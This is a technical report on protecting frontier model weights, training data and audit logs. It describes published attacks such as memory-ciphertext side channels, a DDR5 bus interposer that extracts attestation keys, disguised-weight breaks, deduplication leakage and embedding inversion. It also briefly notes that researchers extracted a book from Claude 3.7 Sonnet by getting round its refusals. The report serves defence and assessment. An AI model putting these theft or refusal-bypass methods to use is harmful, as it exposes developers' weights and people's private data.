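This matters for neural networks because they apply an activation function to the results of each layer. One of the most common, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Suppose ReLU turns the results −2.1, −0.4, 1.7 and −3.0 into 0, 0, 1.7 and 0, and the program writes these in turn to the same address. An observer of the encrypted memory might see 5e, 5e, b1 and 5e, and learn that the first, second and fourth values are equal. Which results are negative depends on the weights, so the pattern of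 repeats reveals some information about them.

*HyperTheft* (Yuan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used such patterns to produce working models. The attacker controls the host and can see the ciphertext of each memory write but cannot decrypt it. The attacker knows what type of input the model takes, such as chest X-rays, and whether it outputs categories or numbers, but not its structure, its training data or its answers. For each address, the attacker records a 1 when two consecutive writes have the same ciphertext and a 0 when they differ.

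The attack uses a hypernetwork, a neural network that outputs the weights of another network. The attacker trains it on their own small models, which in the main tests performed 28 tasks, one for each possible pair of eight image categories. An encoder compresses the record of matches to 64 numbers, and decoders turn these into weights for a small substitute model. During training, the attacker scores the substitute on how well it performs the task, not on how close its weights are to the originals. Training took seven and a half hours (30 rounds of 15 minutes) on one consumer GPU. After that, the attack needed one run of the victim model for a task with two categories and ten runs for a task with ten.

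HyperTheft therefore recovers equivalent behaviour and not the exact weights. The substitutes scored as follows, against 90–95% for the victims on natural images and 94–98% on handwritten digits:

| Victim and task | Accuracy of the substitute |
|---|---|
| Vision transformer, two kinds of digit | 91–97% |
| LeNet, two kinds of natural image | 77–83% |
| ResNet, ten kinds of natural image | 68–73% |
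| The same, with 21 substitutes voting | 91–94% |

The substitutes also reduce the number of queries needed for a further attack, in which a thief queries a model and trains a copy on its answers. To match the victim model, the thief needed at least 80% as many queries as there were examples in the victim's training set, but only about 15% when starting from HyperTheft's weights.

The attacked models were some way from frontier models. They classified images or predicted share prices, and they ran on the CPU. For the vision transformer, Yuan and colleagues placed only the attention layers in the enclave and recovered only those. For the smaller, fully protected models, they produced the records with a simulator because the tool for real AMD machines did not yet support the necessary firmware. Building a small substitute that sorts images into ten categories is also a much smaller achievement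 than copying a model that writes software.

Another reason for doubt is that when a model runs on protected GPUs, nearly all intermediate results stay in GPU memory, which the host cannot read even as ciphertext. Identical data also produces different ciphertext in the staging buffer, because the GPU changes the initialisation vector for every transfer. However, the processor's main memory is still encrypted deterministically, and it holds the keys, which are much smaller and more valuable than activations.

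### Reading the memory bus

Processor makers had partly countered such attacks by hiding the ciphertext from software. Intel TDX returns zeros when an outside program reads protected memory, and AMD added "ciphertext hiding" to SEV-SNP on its Zen 5 processors. Neither measure changes the electrical signals between the processor and its memory modules.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed an attack that reads those signals. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a DDR5 memory module and its socket and copies the traffic to a logic analyser. The researchers built the set-up for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a simple soldering iron. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

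The interposer can monitor only one memory channel, so the team modified the host's operating system to place the addresses they wanted to observe on that channel. They also emptied the processor's cases so that data had to travel over the bus, and paused the enclave at chosen moments. They targeted the Intel enclave that holds the Provisioning Certification Key. Both TDX and SGX, Intel's older enclaves for single programs, rely on this key for attestation.

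To sign a message, this enclave picks a secret random number k and multiplies a point on an elliptic curve by it. The software speeds this up with a table of precomputed points, and reads one entry for each group of bits in k. With groups of 4 bits, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit k requires 64 reads. Because the encryption is deterministic, the team could build a dictionary of the ciphertexts that belong to the entries and match each read against it, which spelled out k. The private key d then follows from one signature (r, s) on a message with hash h:

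d = (s·k − h) / r modulo n,

where n is the size of the group of points. One signing operation was enough, on a machine that Intel's own service rated as fully up to date.

Anyone with this key can sign a false statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine TDX machine. The team used the key to defeat NVIDIA's protection without attacking the GPU. They presented a genuine NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran workloads, including a front end for a language model, outside any enclave. If the invented laboratory's key service had relied on the same checks, it would have sent the 32-byte data key to a machine whose owner could read everything.

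On AMD's Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, inside a confidential virtual machine with ciphertext hiding available. OpenSSL runs in constant time to protect against attackers who measure how long each step takes, but this does not prevent equal values from producing equal ciphertexts.

The attacker must be able to open the server and also control its operating system. A remote intruder cannot do this, but a data-centre technician or a cloud provider under pressure from a government might. The manufacturers leave it to the operator to guard against such people. Intel's announcement about the attack, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintains that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, the company's position on Wiretap and Battering RAM, two earlier interposer attacks on DDR4 memory. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments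 through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation, for the same reason. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that a microcode update cannot change memory encryption on existing processors, so they expect the method to keep working for the foreseeable future.

At SL4, RAND wants enclaves that include protection against physical attacks, but the two main suppliers of server processors say theirs do not protect against this one. The laboratory therefore has to provide the protection itself with locked cages, cameras, seals and a record of who opened which server. Some blockchain projects now also verify that a processor is in a known data centre, or accept only processors on a list. A laboratory that owns its servers can easily keep such a list, which would have stopped a forger who had no key from a listed machine.

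Physical security does not protect against flaws that software can exploit. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, published in May 2026, describes two attacks that together compromise AMD's EPYC Milan, a processor generation from 2021. MilanLaunchy exploits the way the security processor decrypts its firmware to run the attacker's code there. BadFuse then uses weak access controls to read a secret seed from the chip's fuses. AMD uses this seed to derive the keys that sign attestation reports, one for each firmware version, so that a verifier can insist on patched firmware. A thief who has the seed can also derive the key for the patched version and sign a report falsely claiming that the machine has been updated. New firmware may block the attack, but it cannot replace a leaked seed. The safest course is to remove Milan machines from the key policy.

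### Access patterns and activation functions

Encryption does not hide which parts of memory a program uses. With SGX, the untrusted operating system manages memory in 4 KiB pages, and it can block access to a page and record when the enclave tries to access it. Some activation-function code follows different paths for different input ranges, and those paths may lie on different pages.

Suppose a neuron computes z = wx + b, and the software switches paths at z = 0 and again at z = 9. The attacker varies the input x and watches the pages to see when the path switches. If the first switch happens at x = 0.5 and the second at x = 2, then w = (9 − 0) / (2 − 0.5) = 6 and b = −3. The attacker finds each switching point by repeatedly halving the range that contains it, and 20 queries narrow that range to about a millionth of its original size.

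In *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025) used this method to attack a small regression network with 11 inputs in an SGX enclave. They recovered all the first-layer weights with an average error below 1%, using about 20 queries per weight. Unlike HyperTheft, this attack recovers the actual weights, but it recovered those in deeper layers only partly and under special conditions.

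The attack does not carry over directly to a large model on GPUs. The attacker must be able to adjust inputs in tiny steps, but a language model receives tokens, each of which selects a fixed list of numbers. The attacker must also see individual memory accesses, which the host cannot follow inside a protected GPU running thousands of calculations at the same time. Even without these obstacles, 20 queries for each of a trillion weights would take more than 600 years at 1,000 queries a second. The attack still matters for small models that run on the processor, such as a classifier that screens prompts. Developers can protect these models by writing activation functions that access the same memory whatever the input.

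### Disguised weights on an ordinary GPU

Some GPUs have no enclave, particularly those in phones, laptops and customers' own servers. Several designs therefore keep a small part of the model in the CPU's enclave and put the rest on the unprotected GPU, with the weights altered to hide their real values. The GPU does most of the arithmetic on the altered weights, and the enclave corrects the results. The correction has to be quick, or it would cancel out the time saved by using the GPU.

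A typical method shuffles the rows of a weight matrix and multiplies each row by a secret number. Neither step changes a row's direction. Suppose a company fine-tunes a public model, which changes one row from (3, 4) to (3.1, 4), and then multiplies that row by a secret 2.5. The GPU stores (7.75, 10). An attacker compares the direction of this stored row with that of every row in the public model and finds that (3, 4) has almost the same direction. The attacker then divides the stored row's length, 12.65, by the public row's length, 5, and estimates the secret number as 2.53. Dividing the stored row by 2.53 gives (3.06, 3.95), which is close to the private row.

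In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) used this principle to attack language models and broke all the lightweight disguises they tested. The attack needs a public model related to the secret one, so it threatens a company that fine-tunes open weights much more than a laboratory that trains from scratch and has never released a related model.

Other designs disguise the data sent to the GPU. The enclave adds a random mask r to its values x, and the GPU returns W(x + r) = Wx + Wr. The enclave then subtracts Wr to get Wx. Computing Wr for a new mask takes as much work as computing Wx, so some systems compute Wr for a few masks in advance and mix those masks differently for each request.

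Reusing stored masks makes the system vulnerable. If it mixes ten stored masks to hide each value x, and x has 4,096 numbers, every resulting mask lies in the same 10 of 4,096 dimensions. An attacker can submit one prompt 11 times and subtract the first masked value from the other ten. The prompt cancels out, and the ten differences normally reveal all the directions a mask can take. The attacker can then ignore those directions and read the rest of x, which helps to undo a shuffling of the weights. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, exploited this reuse to recover the secrets of one layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model in about six minutes.

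Designers have proposed stronger disguises in response, but these have had little scrutiny. A laboratory should keep the whole of a frontier model inside protected hardware. Partial shielding makes more sense for a model whose theft would cost money but endanger nobody.

### What an assessor can check

Documents can show that a system is supposed to release keys only to approved enclaves, but most of the following checks need a live server. Several of the checks are attempts that should fail.

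1. Obtain an attestation document from a production server and verify it independently, up to the manufacturer's root certificate. Compile the loader from its source and compare the hashes.
2. Change one byte of the loader and request the data key. Repeat the test with debug mode on, with the GPU's protection off and with every retired version of the loader. The key service should refuse each time.
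3. Replay an old attestation document, and present the GPU report of one server from another. If the second attempt succeeds, the system has the weakness that TEE.fail exploited. The virtual machine should accept only the report of the GPU with which it has just agreed its session keys.
4. List everyone who can edit the key policy, including the cloud provider's staff, and try to make a change with only one person's approval.
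5. Ask for the model and serial number of each processor that may receive the key. Look for generations with known key extraction, and check that the service rejects a genuine processor that is not on the list.
6. Inspect the physical protection of the servers. Establish who can open a machine, how soon anyone would notice, and whether a server that has been opened loses access to the key until somebody has examined its memory modules.
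7. Find out in which mode the GPUs run and whether the links between GPUs and between machines are encrypted. A single-GPU test does not answer this for a model spread over 25.
8. Search for plaintext that leaves the enclave. Likely places are crash reports, debugging output, cached copies on local disks and the list of network addresses that the enclave may contact.
9. Read the record of failed attestations and find out what staff did about them. NVIDIA warns that a legitimate repair to a Hopper GPU's memory changes its measurements, so drivers older than r550.127.05 may reject a sound GPU. The right response is to update the driver. An operator under pressure may have switched the check off, and an assessor should make sure that it is on again.

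## Encrypting training data without losing deduplication, filtering and deletion

Half a dozen programs handle a training corpus before training starts, and most of them have to read the text. The laboratory can still encrypt the stored files as strongly as the weights if it first compares and cleans the documents in a protected environment. Some storage systems instead look for duplicates among encrypted files. This requires weaker, deterministic encryption, which researchers have attacked with some success.

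### From intake to deletion

Suppose the invented laboratory's 60 TB corpus consists of 10 billion documents averaging 6 KB each. After cleaning the documents, the laboratory packs them into 240,000 files of 250 MB, called shards, which the training machines read.

| Step | What the software must see | Recommended protection |
|---|---|---|
| Intake | Each document once, on arrival | Randomised authenticated encryption, with a new data key for each batch |
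| Removing exact duplicates | Whether two documents are equal | Fingerprints made with a secret key |
| Removing near-duplicates; filtering | The full text | An enclave or an isolated network |
| Shuffling | The full text, briefly | The same environment, which writes equal-sized shards under new keys |
| Training | The full text, in bulk | Shard keys released only to approved training machines |
| Deletion | Where the document is | Rewriting the shard and destroying its old key |

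The intake server handles plaintext, so an intruder there can read whatever is arriving. The server can keep earlier batches out of reach by encrypting each one under a fresh AES-GCM key, wrapping that key with the key service's public key and erasing its own copy of the key. It can then add batches to the store but not decrypt them. *AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance from the US National Security Agency and five other agencies in the US, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, advises digitally signing a dataset when it arrives so that later changes can be detected. Neither measure shows that the content is accurate. Allen and colleagues observe that a trusted computer can establish which website some data came from, but not whether the website was right.

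To find exact duplicates, software only needs to know which documents are equal. It can calculate a fingerprint F = HMAC(k, M) for each document M, where HMAC is a hash function that also takes a secret key k. Equal documents have equal fingerprints, and the index takes 320 GB at 32 bytes per document. A hash without a key would find the same duplicates, but anyone with a stolen index could then hash a document of their own and check whether it is listed. Alpay and Alpay (2026) warn in *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* that a bare hash of a diary is neither encryption nor access control. The checksums that engineers keep to detect damaged files have the same weakness, so they belong in an encrypted list.

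Fingerprints do not help with near-duplicates. Two copies of a news article that differ only in the date at the top have unrelated fingerprints, so the software has to compare their word sequences to match them. Filters, including classifiers, also need the unencrypted text. Both jobs should therefore run in a confidential virtual machine, or at least on machines that can connect only to the corpus store.

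Filtering also creates a hazard, because a laboratory that removes instructions for making weapons from its corpus ends up with those instructions gathered in one place. It should destroy this collection or encrypt it under a separate key that very few people can use.

Shuffling puts the documents in random order so that the model does not train on long runs of similar pages. A program could shuffle the documents without decrypting them, but the unchanged ciphertexts would let the storage server link each document's old and new positions. Decrypting the documents, shuffling them and encrypting them again with fresh nonces breaks that link.

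Encryption hardly slows training down. A run that reads 60 TB over 90 days averages 7.7 MB per second, and a processor core that can decrypt 4 GB per second would spend about 0.2% of its time decrypting that data. As with the weights, leaving decrypted copies on local disks can't be justified by speed.

### Deleting one document

Suppose an author asks the laboratory to delete an essay, and the index shows copies in five shards. The laboratory can rewrite those five without the essay, which means processing 1.25 GB. Deleting the essay from backups is harder, because they still contain the old shards.

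Giving each shard its own key solves this, because destroying the old key makes every backup of that shard unreadable. The NSA lists this method, called cryptographic erasure, among its ways to dispose of data. Although the wrapped key for the weights is stored next to them, a shard's wrapped key must be stored separately. Otherwise the shard's backup would include the wrapped key, and the master key could still unwrap it.

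The laboratory can keep all 240,000 shard keys in one 7.7 MB table, encrypted under a table key in the hardware module. After a round of deletions, it writes a new table with new keys for the rewritten shards, encrypts it under a new table key and destroys the old table key. Old copies of the table can then no longer be decrypted. This works only if the laboratory also destroys any backup of the old table key and no machine has cached the old shard keys.

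Giving each document its own key would avoid rewriting shards but would enlarge the key table from 7.7 MB to 320 GB. Rewriting a few shards is simpler unless there are thousands of deletion requests.

### Keys made from the file itself

Duplicates are a problem for storage providers as well as model developers. Li, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Information Leakage in Encrypted Deduplication via Frequency Analysis*, cite field studies in which keeping one copy of repeated data saved 50% of ordinary storage and up to 98% of backup storage. If 12 research teams each upload the same 2 TB public dataset, a provider that recognises the copies stores 2 TB instead of 24 TB. Ordinary encryption prevents this saving because each team uses its own key, so the provider receives 12 unrelated ciphertexts.

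Message-locked encryption gets round the problem by deriving the key from the file. In its best-known form, convergent encryption, the uploader of a file M calculates

K = H(M), C = E(K, M), T = H(C),

where H is a hash function, E is deterministic encryption and T is a tag by which the server recognises duplicates. All 12 teams arrive at the same K and therefore the same ciphertext C. The server keeps one copy, and each team keeps K, protected by its own secret key.

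Anyone who has the file can do the same calculation, which makes a confirmation attack possible. Say a competitor has stolen the laboratory's encrypted backup and wants to know whether the corpus includes a particular medical textbook. The competitor buys the book, hashes the file to get K, encrypts it with K and gets a ciphertext beginning 4be9…07. If the backup contains the same ciphertext, the laboratory has the book. Finding no match proves less, because a single different byte in the laboratory's copy changes the whole ciphertext.

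An attacker who doesn't have the file can sometimes guess it. For example, a clinic might send every patient the same letter except for the name, the date of birth and one of 20 diagnoses. If the attacker knows the wording and one patient's name, a century of possible birth dates leaves 36,525 × 20 = 730,500 possible letters. At 100,000 hashes and encryptions a second, a computer can try them all in just over seven seconds, and the match reveals the diagnosis.

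Bellare, Keelveedhi and Ristenpart, in *Message-Locked Encryption and Secure Deduplication*, show that with any scheme of this type, an attacker can find a file in about s attempts if it is one of s possibilities. They therefore define security only for unpredictable files, and measure unpredictability by min-entropy, −log₂ p, where p is the probability of the most likely file. If all 730,500 letters are equally likely, the min-entropy is about 19.5 bits, so a 256-bit cipher protects the letter no better than a 19.5-bit key would.

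The tags can also let an attacker replace another user's file. In one variant, the uploader supplies the tag H(K) and the server does not check it against the ciphertext. An attacker who has a copy of a document can upload a corrupted version with the genuine tag. When the laboratory uploads the real document, the server treats it as a duplicate and discards it, and the laboratory later downloads the attacker's version. An attacker could plant false material in training data this way. Bellare and colleagues found the flaw in the variant used by the Tahoe file system. Plain convergent encryption avoids it because the server can calculate the tag from the ciphertext it received. Two faster schemes in their paper prevent the substitution but still let an attacker make the honest user's file unrecoverable.

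### Adding a key server

Keelveedhi, Bellare and Ristenpart (2013), in *DupLESS*, add a secret that the attacker does not have. The uploader asks a key server for the file's key, which depends on the file's fingerprint and on a secret S that never leaves the server:

K = F(S, H(M)).

Identical files still get identical keys, so deduplication works, and Keelveedhi and colleagues report speed and space savings close to those for unencrypted data. A thief with only the stolen backup can no longer test guesses, because each test requires a request to the key server. The server can limit requests to slow an attacker down.

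Limits on key requests do not suit a training corpus well, because the laboratory's own software needs about 3,900 keys a second to encrypt 10 billion documents in 30 days. At that rate, an intruder who took over the intake account could request keys for all 730,500 possible letters in just over three minutes. The laboratory could close the account between batches and give everyone else a much lower limit. Li and colleagues point out that if an attacker compromises the key server itself, the scheme, like convergent encryption, protects only unpredictable files.

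Replacing keys is also awkward because a new S produces ciphertexts that don't match the old ones, so the system would store everything twice until it had re-encrypted the old files. *The Design and Implementation of a Rekeying-aware Encrypted Deduplication Storage System* (2016) describes a system built to allow key changes while keeping deduplication.

### What the order of chunks gives away

A key server does not reduce equality leakage. Many storage systems split files into chunks of a few kilobytes and deduplicate those, and anyone who watches the upload can see which encrypted chunks repeat. Frequency analysis, which matches the most common ciphertext with the most common plaintext and so on down the ranking, reveals little here on its own because most chunks are rare and have the same count as many others.

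The order of the chunks makes the attack far stronger, because chunks that are neighbours in one version of a dataset are usually neighbours in the next. Suppose an attacker has last month's data in plaintext, where N is a licence notice and a, b and c are passages of text, and watches this month's encrypted upload:

- Last month: N a b N c N a b
- This month: 7 2 9 7 4 7 2 9 7 5

N and 7 are the most frequent, so 7 is probably N. Counts alone aren't enough to distinguish a from b, since both appear twice. But a follows N most often, and 2 follows 7 most often, so 2 is probably a. The next neighbour identifies 9 as b. Either 4 or 5 could be c, because each follows 7 once.

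Li and colleagues ran this attack on five monthly backups of six users' home directories, totalling 2.7 TB. When the attacker had the previous month's backup in plaintext, counting how often chunks occurred identified no more than 0.0001% of the distinct chunks in the latest backup. Following neighbouring chunks identified 23.2%, and also using chunk sizes raised this to 33.6%. On virtual-machine images cut into equal chunks, where size doesn't help identify them, the best result from this kind of comparison was 14.5%. The share identified fell below 0.005% when the attacker's plaintext copy dated from before several weeks of heavy changes.

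The attacker has to see the chunks in their original order before the server removes duplicates. This is realistic for a persistent attacker on the upload path but not for a thief who later copies shuffled storage. The attack also identifies only text that the attacker already has, so it cannot reveal the contents of a new document. It can show which old documents are still stored and where, which could let an attacker damage a chosen file.

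These conditions are easier to meet for training data than for private home directories, because anyone can download the public pages in a corpus. In one experiment, Li and colleagues generated ten successive backups from a public Ubuntu disk image and gave the attacker only that image. The attack identified 18.8% of the first backup and 12.7% of the tenth. The same method might show a competitor which public documents the filters had kept in a training corpus.

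Their defence sometimes encrypts identical chunks to different ciphertexts. The software groups neighbouring chunks into segments and encrypts each segment's chunks with one key, derived from the smallest fingerprint in the segment. The chance that two segments share their smallest fingerprint equals the number of chunks they have in common divided by the number of distinct chunks across both. If 10 of a segment's 250 chunks change between two versions, the chance is 240/260, or 92%. Most duplicates therefore still match, but enough get a different key to disturb the ranking. The software also shuffles the chunks within each segment. On the home directories, the two measures together reduced the recovered share to 0.23%, while the storage saving fell by at most 3.6%.

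### Deduplicating before encryption

A laboratory that owns its whole corpus can avoid these attacks by removing duplicates inside its own cleaning environment and then using randomised encryption. The stored data then contains no repeated ciphertexts, and an outsider cannot encrypt a candidate document and look for a match. Message-locked encryption, which derives keys from content, is for people who share storage but not keys, so it makes sense mainly when several organisations pool data with a provider that none of them trusts. Even then, it suits large, unpredictable files but not forms, short messages or medical letters.

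Deduplicating data before encrypting it still leaks some information through the size of what is stored. *Injection Attacks Against End-to-End Encrypted Applications* (2024) describes such a leak in WhatsApp's encrypted backups, which keep one copy of each attachment even when several people send it. Someone who sends a victim a photograph and can measure the backup's size may infer whether the victim already had the photograph. A person who publishes web pages for a laboratory's crawler could try the same attack on an encrypted corpus. The signal is easy to hide, because the crawler adds many other documents at the same time and the laboratory can pad its shards to a fixed size.

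Padding matters more if the laboratory encrypts documents one by one. A single length does little to identify a document among 10 billion, but several consecutive lengths can identify a known sequence of documents. If no more than one document in 5,000 has any particular length and the lengths are independent, the probability that five given lengths appear in a row at a given place is at most 1 in 3 × 10^18. An attacker who has a public collection in its original order could use such runs to find it in the encrypted corpus. Shuffling the documents and encrypting them in shards of exactly 250 MB hides these runs. With one message per shard, the nonces and tags add less than 7 MB to the whole corpus.

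The order in which a training job reads the encrypted shards can also reveal information about the data. Developers often train on their best material several times and on the rest once. If each shard contains one type of text and the job reads 300 of them four times, the operator of the storage server can tell how many shards the laboratory values most, and possibly which supplier they came from. Mixing the sources within every shard hides this. If the laboratory wants four passes over its medical texts, it can put four copies in different shards before encrypting them, which takes some extra storage. The operator can then still see when a run starts, stops or returns to an earlier checkpoint, but not which texts are being used.

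### Embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings have similar embeddings, so laboratories use them to find near-duplicates, sort documents by topic and look up passages. Embeddings look like harmless statistics, and a team may store them in an ordinary search database even though it encrypts the text. With 1,024 two-byte numbers per document, the laboratory's embeddings would take up about 20 TB, a third as much as the corpus.

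An attacker with the same embedding model can test guesses against stored embeddings. Suppose each embedding has only two numbers, and a stored one is (0.60, 0.80). The attacker embeds "The merger closes in March" and gets (0.64, 0.77), then embeds a sentence about football and gets (0.98, 0.20). Similarity to the stored embedding, usually measured as the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, is 0.999 for the merger sentence and 0.75 for the football sentence, so the stored text is probably about the merger. This confirmation attack does not need the exact wording, whereas the one on convergent encryption fails if the guess differs by even a comma.

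Attackers can also reconstruct text from its embedding. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023), Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues trained a model to guess a text, embed the guess, compare the result with the target embedding and correct the guess. They recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly. Longer passages are harder to recover, but an attacker may want only names and topics.

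Embeddings therefore need randomised encryption in storage and the same deletion procedure as the text. If the laboratory deletes an essay but keeps its embedding, the embedding still reveals much of what the essay was about. The search compares numbers and should run in the cleaning environment.

### Official guidance

The 2025 joint guidance is mainly for organisations that use AI systems in their daily work, including defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It is not specifically for frontier developers, but most of it applies to a training corpus. NSA and its partners recommend AES-256, certified storage devices, and encryption at rest, in transit and during processing, with the processing done in enclaves. They also recommend quantum-resistant signatures on datasets, with each later revision signed by whoever made it.

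The guidance recommends keeping an append-only, signed record of every change, but this conflicts with deletion, and the guidance also notes that older material may have to be deleted. A laboratory can do both if the permanent record contains keyed fingerprints, dates and signatures but no text. It can then prove that it removed a document without keeping the document. The guidance also calls for a new entry whenever someone permanently alters a data element. For 10 billion documents, storing the cleaning program with the fingerprints of its inputs and outputs is more practical than keeping every intermediate version.

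Newer publications have a wider scope. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) revised its guidance on AI supply chains in March with agencies from seven other countries, including Japan, South Korea and Singapore. TechInformed's *NSA and allies issue AI supply chain risk guidance* reports that the guidance names training data as one of six components that can introduce vulnerabilities. NIST is developing lists of security controls for AI, and one part covers training data and model weights. It has renamed the project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. A broader NIST document, the Cyber AI Profile, was a preliminary draft when participants discussed it at a workshop in January 2026 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*). An assessor can already hold a laboratory to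 the 2025 recommendations, but should check the status of the NIST documents before citing them as requirements.

### What the model remembers

A trained model can reproduce parts of its training text for people who don't have the decryption key. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues showed this for ChatGPT in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). When they asked it to repeat one word forever, it eventually produced other text, some of which came from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages word for word.

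Later models have also reproduced long texts. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues gave models the opening of a book and repeatedly asked them to continue. They recovered about 77% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and about 96% of a book from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet after getting round its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped at about 4%. Famous novels are easier to extract because the web contains many copies and quotations of them, and models memorise repeated text most readily. Removing duplicates therefore protects privacy as well as saving storage.

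Most of the invented laboratory's corpus cannot be in the weights word for word, because the corpus would take up six times as much space as the weights even if it were compressed to a fifth of its size. But nobody can be sure in advance which part the model will retain, and that part may include a private document that appears only once.

Encrypting the corpus does not stop the trained model from revealing its training data, because training works on the plaintext. Knodel and colleagues conclude that a company cannot train a shared model on end-to-end encrypted messages and still claim end-to-end encryption. Their conclusion would still hold if the training ran inside an enclave but the finished model answered other people's questions.

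Destroying the key to a shard likewise removes the stored text but not what a model has learned from it. The laboratory should record which shards went into which model, so that it knows which models a deletion request affects. It can retrain those models without the document, which is reliable but expensive, or adjust their weights to suppress it, usually without proof that the information is gone. An output filter may block the passage but leaves it in the weights for anyone who steals them. The remaining option, differential privacy, has to be planned before training. NSA recommends this technique, which adds calibrated noise so that no single record can influence the model by more than a set amount. More noise gives stronger protection but usually makes the model less accurate.

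## Writing audit logs that can be encrypted and still searched

Audit logs are written continuously, on machines that also handle customers' prompts. These machines are more exposed than a storage vault, so a good design assumes that someone will eventually take one over. A machine that writes log entries doesn't need to read them afterwards. If it keeps no key that decrypts old entries, an intruder can read and falsify only the entries it writes after the takeover. Investigators must be able to search old entries months later, but some of the fastest search methods are unsuitable because they require the writing machine to store a secret.

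### Keys that change with every entry

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, described such a design in 1998. A logging machine, which an attacker might capture, shares a random secret A₀ with a trusted machine that it contacts only occasionally. To write entry j, which consists of data D and a type W such as "file access", the logging machine does the following:

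1. It derives an encryption key from the current secret, K_j = H("Encryption Key", W_j, A_j), where H is a hash function, and encrypts the data to get the ciphertext C_j.
2. It extends a hash chain, Y_j = H(Y_{j−1}, C_j, W_j), so that each value depends on every earlier entry.
3. It computes an authentication code for the chain value, Z_j = MAC(A_j, Y_j), which nobody can produce without A_j.
4. It stores W_j, C_j, Y_j and Z_j.
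5. It calculates the next secret, A_{j+1} = H("Increment Hash", A_j), and erases A_j and K_j.

An intruder who takes control of the logging machine after entry 5,000 finds A₅₀₀₁, but cannot work out A₅₀₀₀ or any earlier secret from it, because nobody can run a hash function backwards. This property is called forward security. If entry 4,990 records the intruder's first login, the intruder would need A₄₉₉₀ to compute a new authentication code for a changed entry, and that secret is no longer on the machine. The intruder can delete the entry but cannot forge a valid replacement, so the trusted machine, which can recalculate every secret from A₀, will detect the gap. It will also detect the loss of the whole log, because the logging machine registers each log with it at the start.

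Schneier and Kelsey note that nothing protects entries written after the takeover, and that cryptography can reveal a deletion but not prevent one. They consider the method unnecessary where a reliable, fast connection lets the logging machine send every entry to the trusted machine immediately. The invented laboratory's data centres normally have such connections, so there the method mainly protects entries waiting to be sent and copies left on local disks. The method also requires that no copy of an old secret survives. If the host takes a weekly snapshot of the logging machine's memory, the secret in that snapshot can decrypt everything the machine has written since.

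That weakness also affects future entries. Someone who copies A₅₀₀₁ from a crash report and then leaves can calculate A₅₀₀₂ and every later secret, and so decrypt any later entry they obtain.

### Encrypting to a public key

Public-key encryption removes this weakness because the logging machine holds no long-term decryption key. Like the intake server for training data, the machine wraps each key with a public key and erases the unwrapped copy, but it uses a new key for every record. The private key stays in a hardware security module. Because no key encrypts two records, NIST's limit on random nonces no longer matters.

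A quantum-resistant version needs much more storage. ML-KEM's strongest setting adds 1,568 bytes for each encrypted key, or 78 GB a day for 50 million records, which themselves take up only 100 GB if they average 2 KB. Each of the laboratory's 300 machines could instead generate one interval key per minute, encrypt only that key with the public key, and derive each record key as HMAC(interval key, record number). This reduces the overhead to about 0.7 GB a day. An intruder on one machine would find at most the current minute's key, which opens about 116 records, and the key service could still give an investigator the key to a single record.

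The public key need not be secret, so anyone who can write to the log store could encrypt a false entry. The laboratory therefore still needs the hash chain and the changing secret, but now only for authentication. Waters, Balfanz and colleagues (2004), in *Building an Encrypted and Searchable Audit Log*, add checkpoints. The logging server periodically publishes its latest chain value to other servers, and anyone holding that value can check all earlier entries. Schneier and Kelsey suggest that machines also record one another's chain values, so that if someone rewrote one machine's past entries, its chain would no longer match the values in the other machines' logs.

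### Fields that can stay readable

The storage system needs a few readable fields to sort records, find their keys and delete them on time. A reasonable division for the laboratory would be:

| Field | Storage | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Machine and record number | Readable | Staff can spot gaps and find the right key |
| Time | Readable to the minute; exact time encrypted | A customer who knows when they sent a prompt could otherwise find its record |
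| Deletion date | Readable | The storage system can remove expired records without a key |
| Entry type | Encrypted, or reduced to a few broad types | A type such as "internal investigation" would warn a suspect |
| Account, tool, model version, outcome | Encrypted | Observers could guess the values from their lengths or frequencies |
| Prompts, answers, file names | Encrypted | They are the sensitive content |

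Schneier and Kelsey leave each log entry's type unencrypted because their trusted machine grants access by type. Each entry's key is derived partly from its type, so an investigator who claims that a restricted entry belongs to a permitted type receives a key that won't decrypt it.

The software should also protect the readable fields against changes by including them in AES-GCM's associated data. Otherwise an intruder could move a record's deletion date earlier, and the storage system would automatically delete the evidence.

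### Deletion and retention

Schneier and Kelsey's hash chain covers the ciphertext, not the plaintext, so a verifier can check entries without reading them. Removing a record would break the chain, but the laboratory can handle a deletion request by destroying the record's key and leaving the ciphertext in place, which keeps the chain valid.

To make this work for one user, the laboratory gives every account its own key pair. At the start of a session, the logging machine generates a session key to encrypt the user's prompts and answers, then encrypts that key with the account's public key. It encrypts the result again with the usual record encryption, which hides which account is involved. When the user asks for deletion, the key service destroys the account's private key. For 20 million accounts and 64 bytes per private key, the table of keys takes up 1.3 GB. Old backups of the table must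 also become unreadable, as with the keys to training shards.

If an employee opens a customer's conversation without good reason, the record of that access should not disappear when the customer deletes their account. The laboratory can encrypt the conversation under the customer's key and the record of the employee's action under a separate security key that deletion requests do not affect. It should also check the search index, which may still connect the deleted account with its records.

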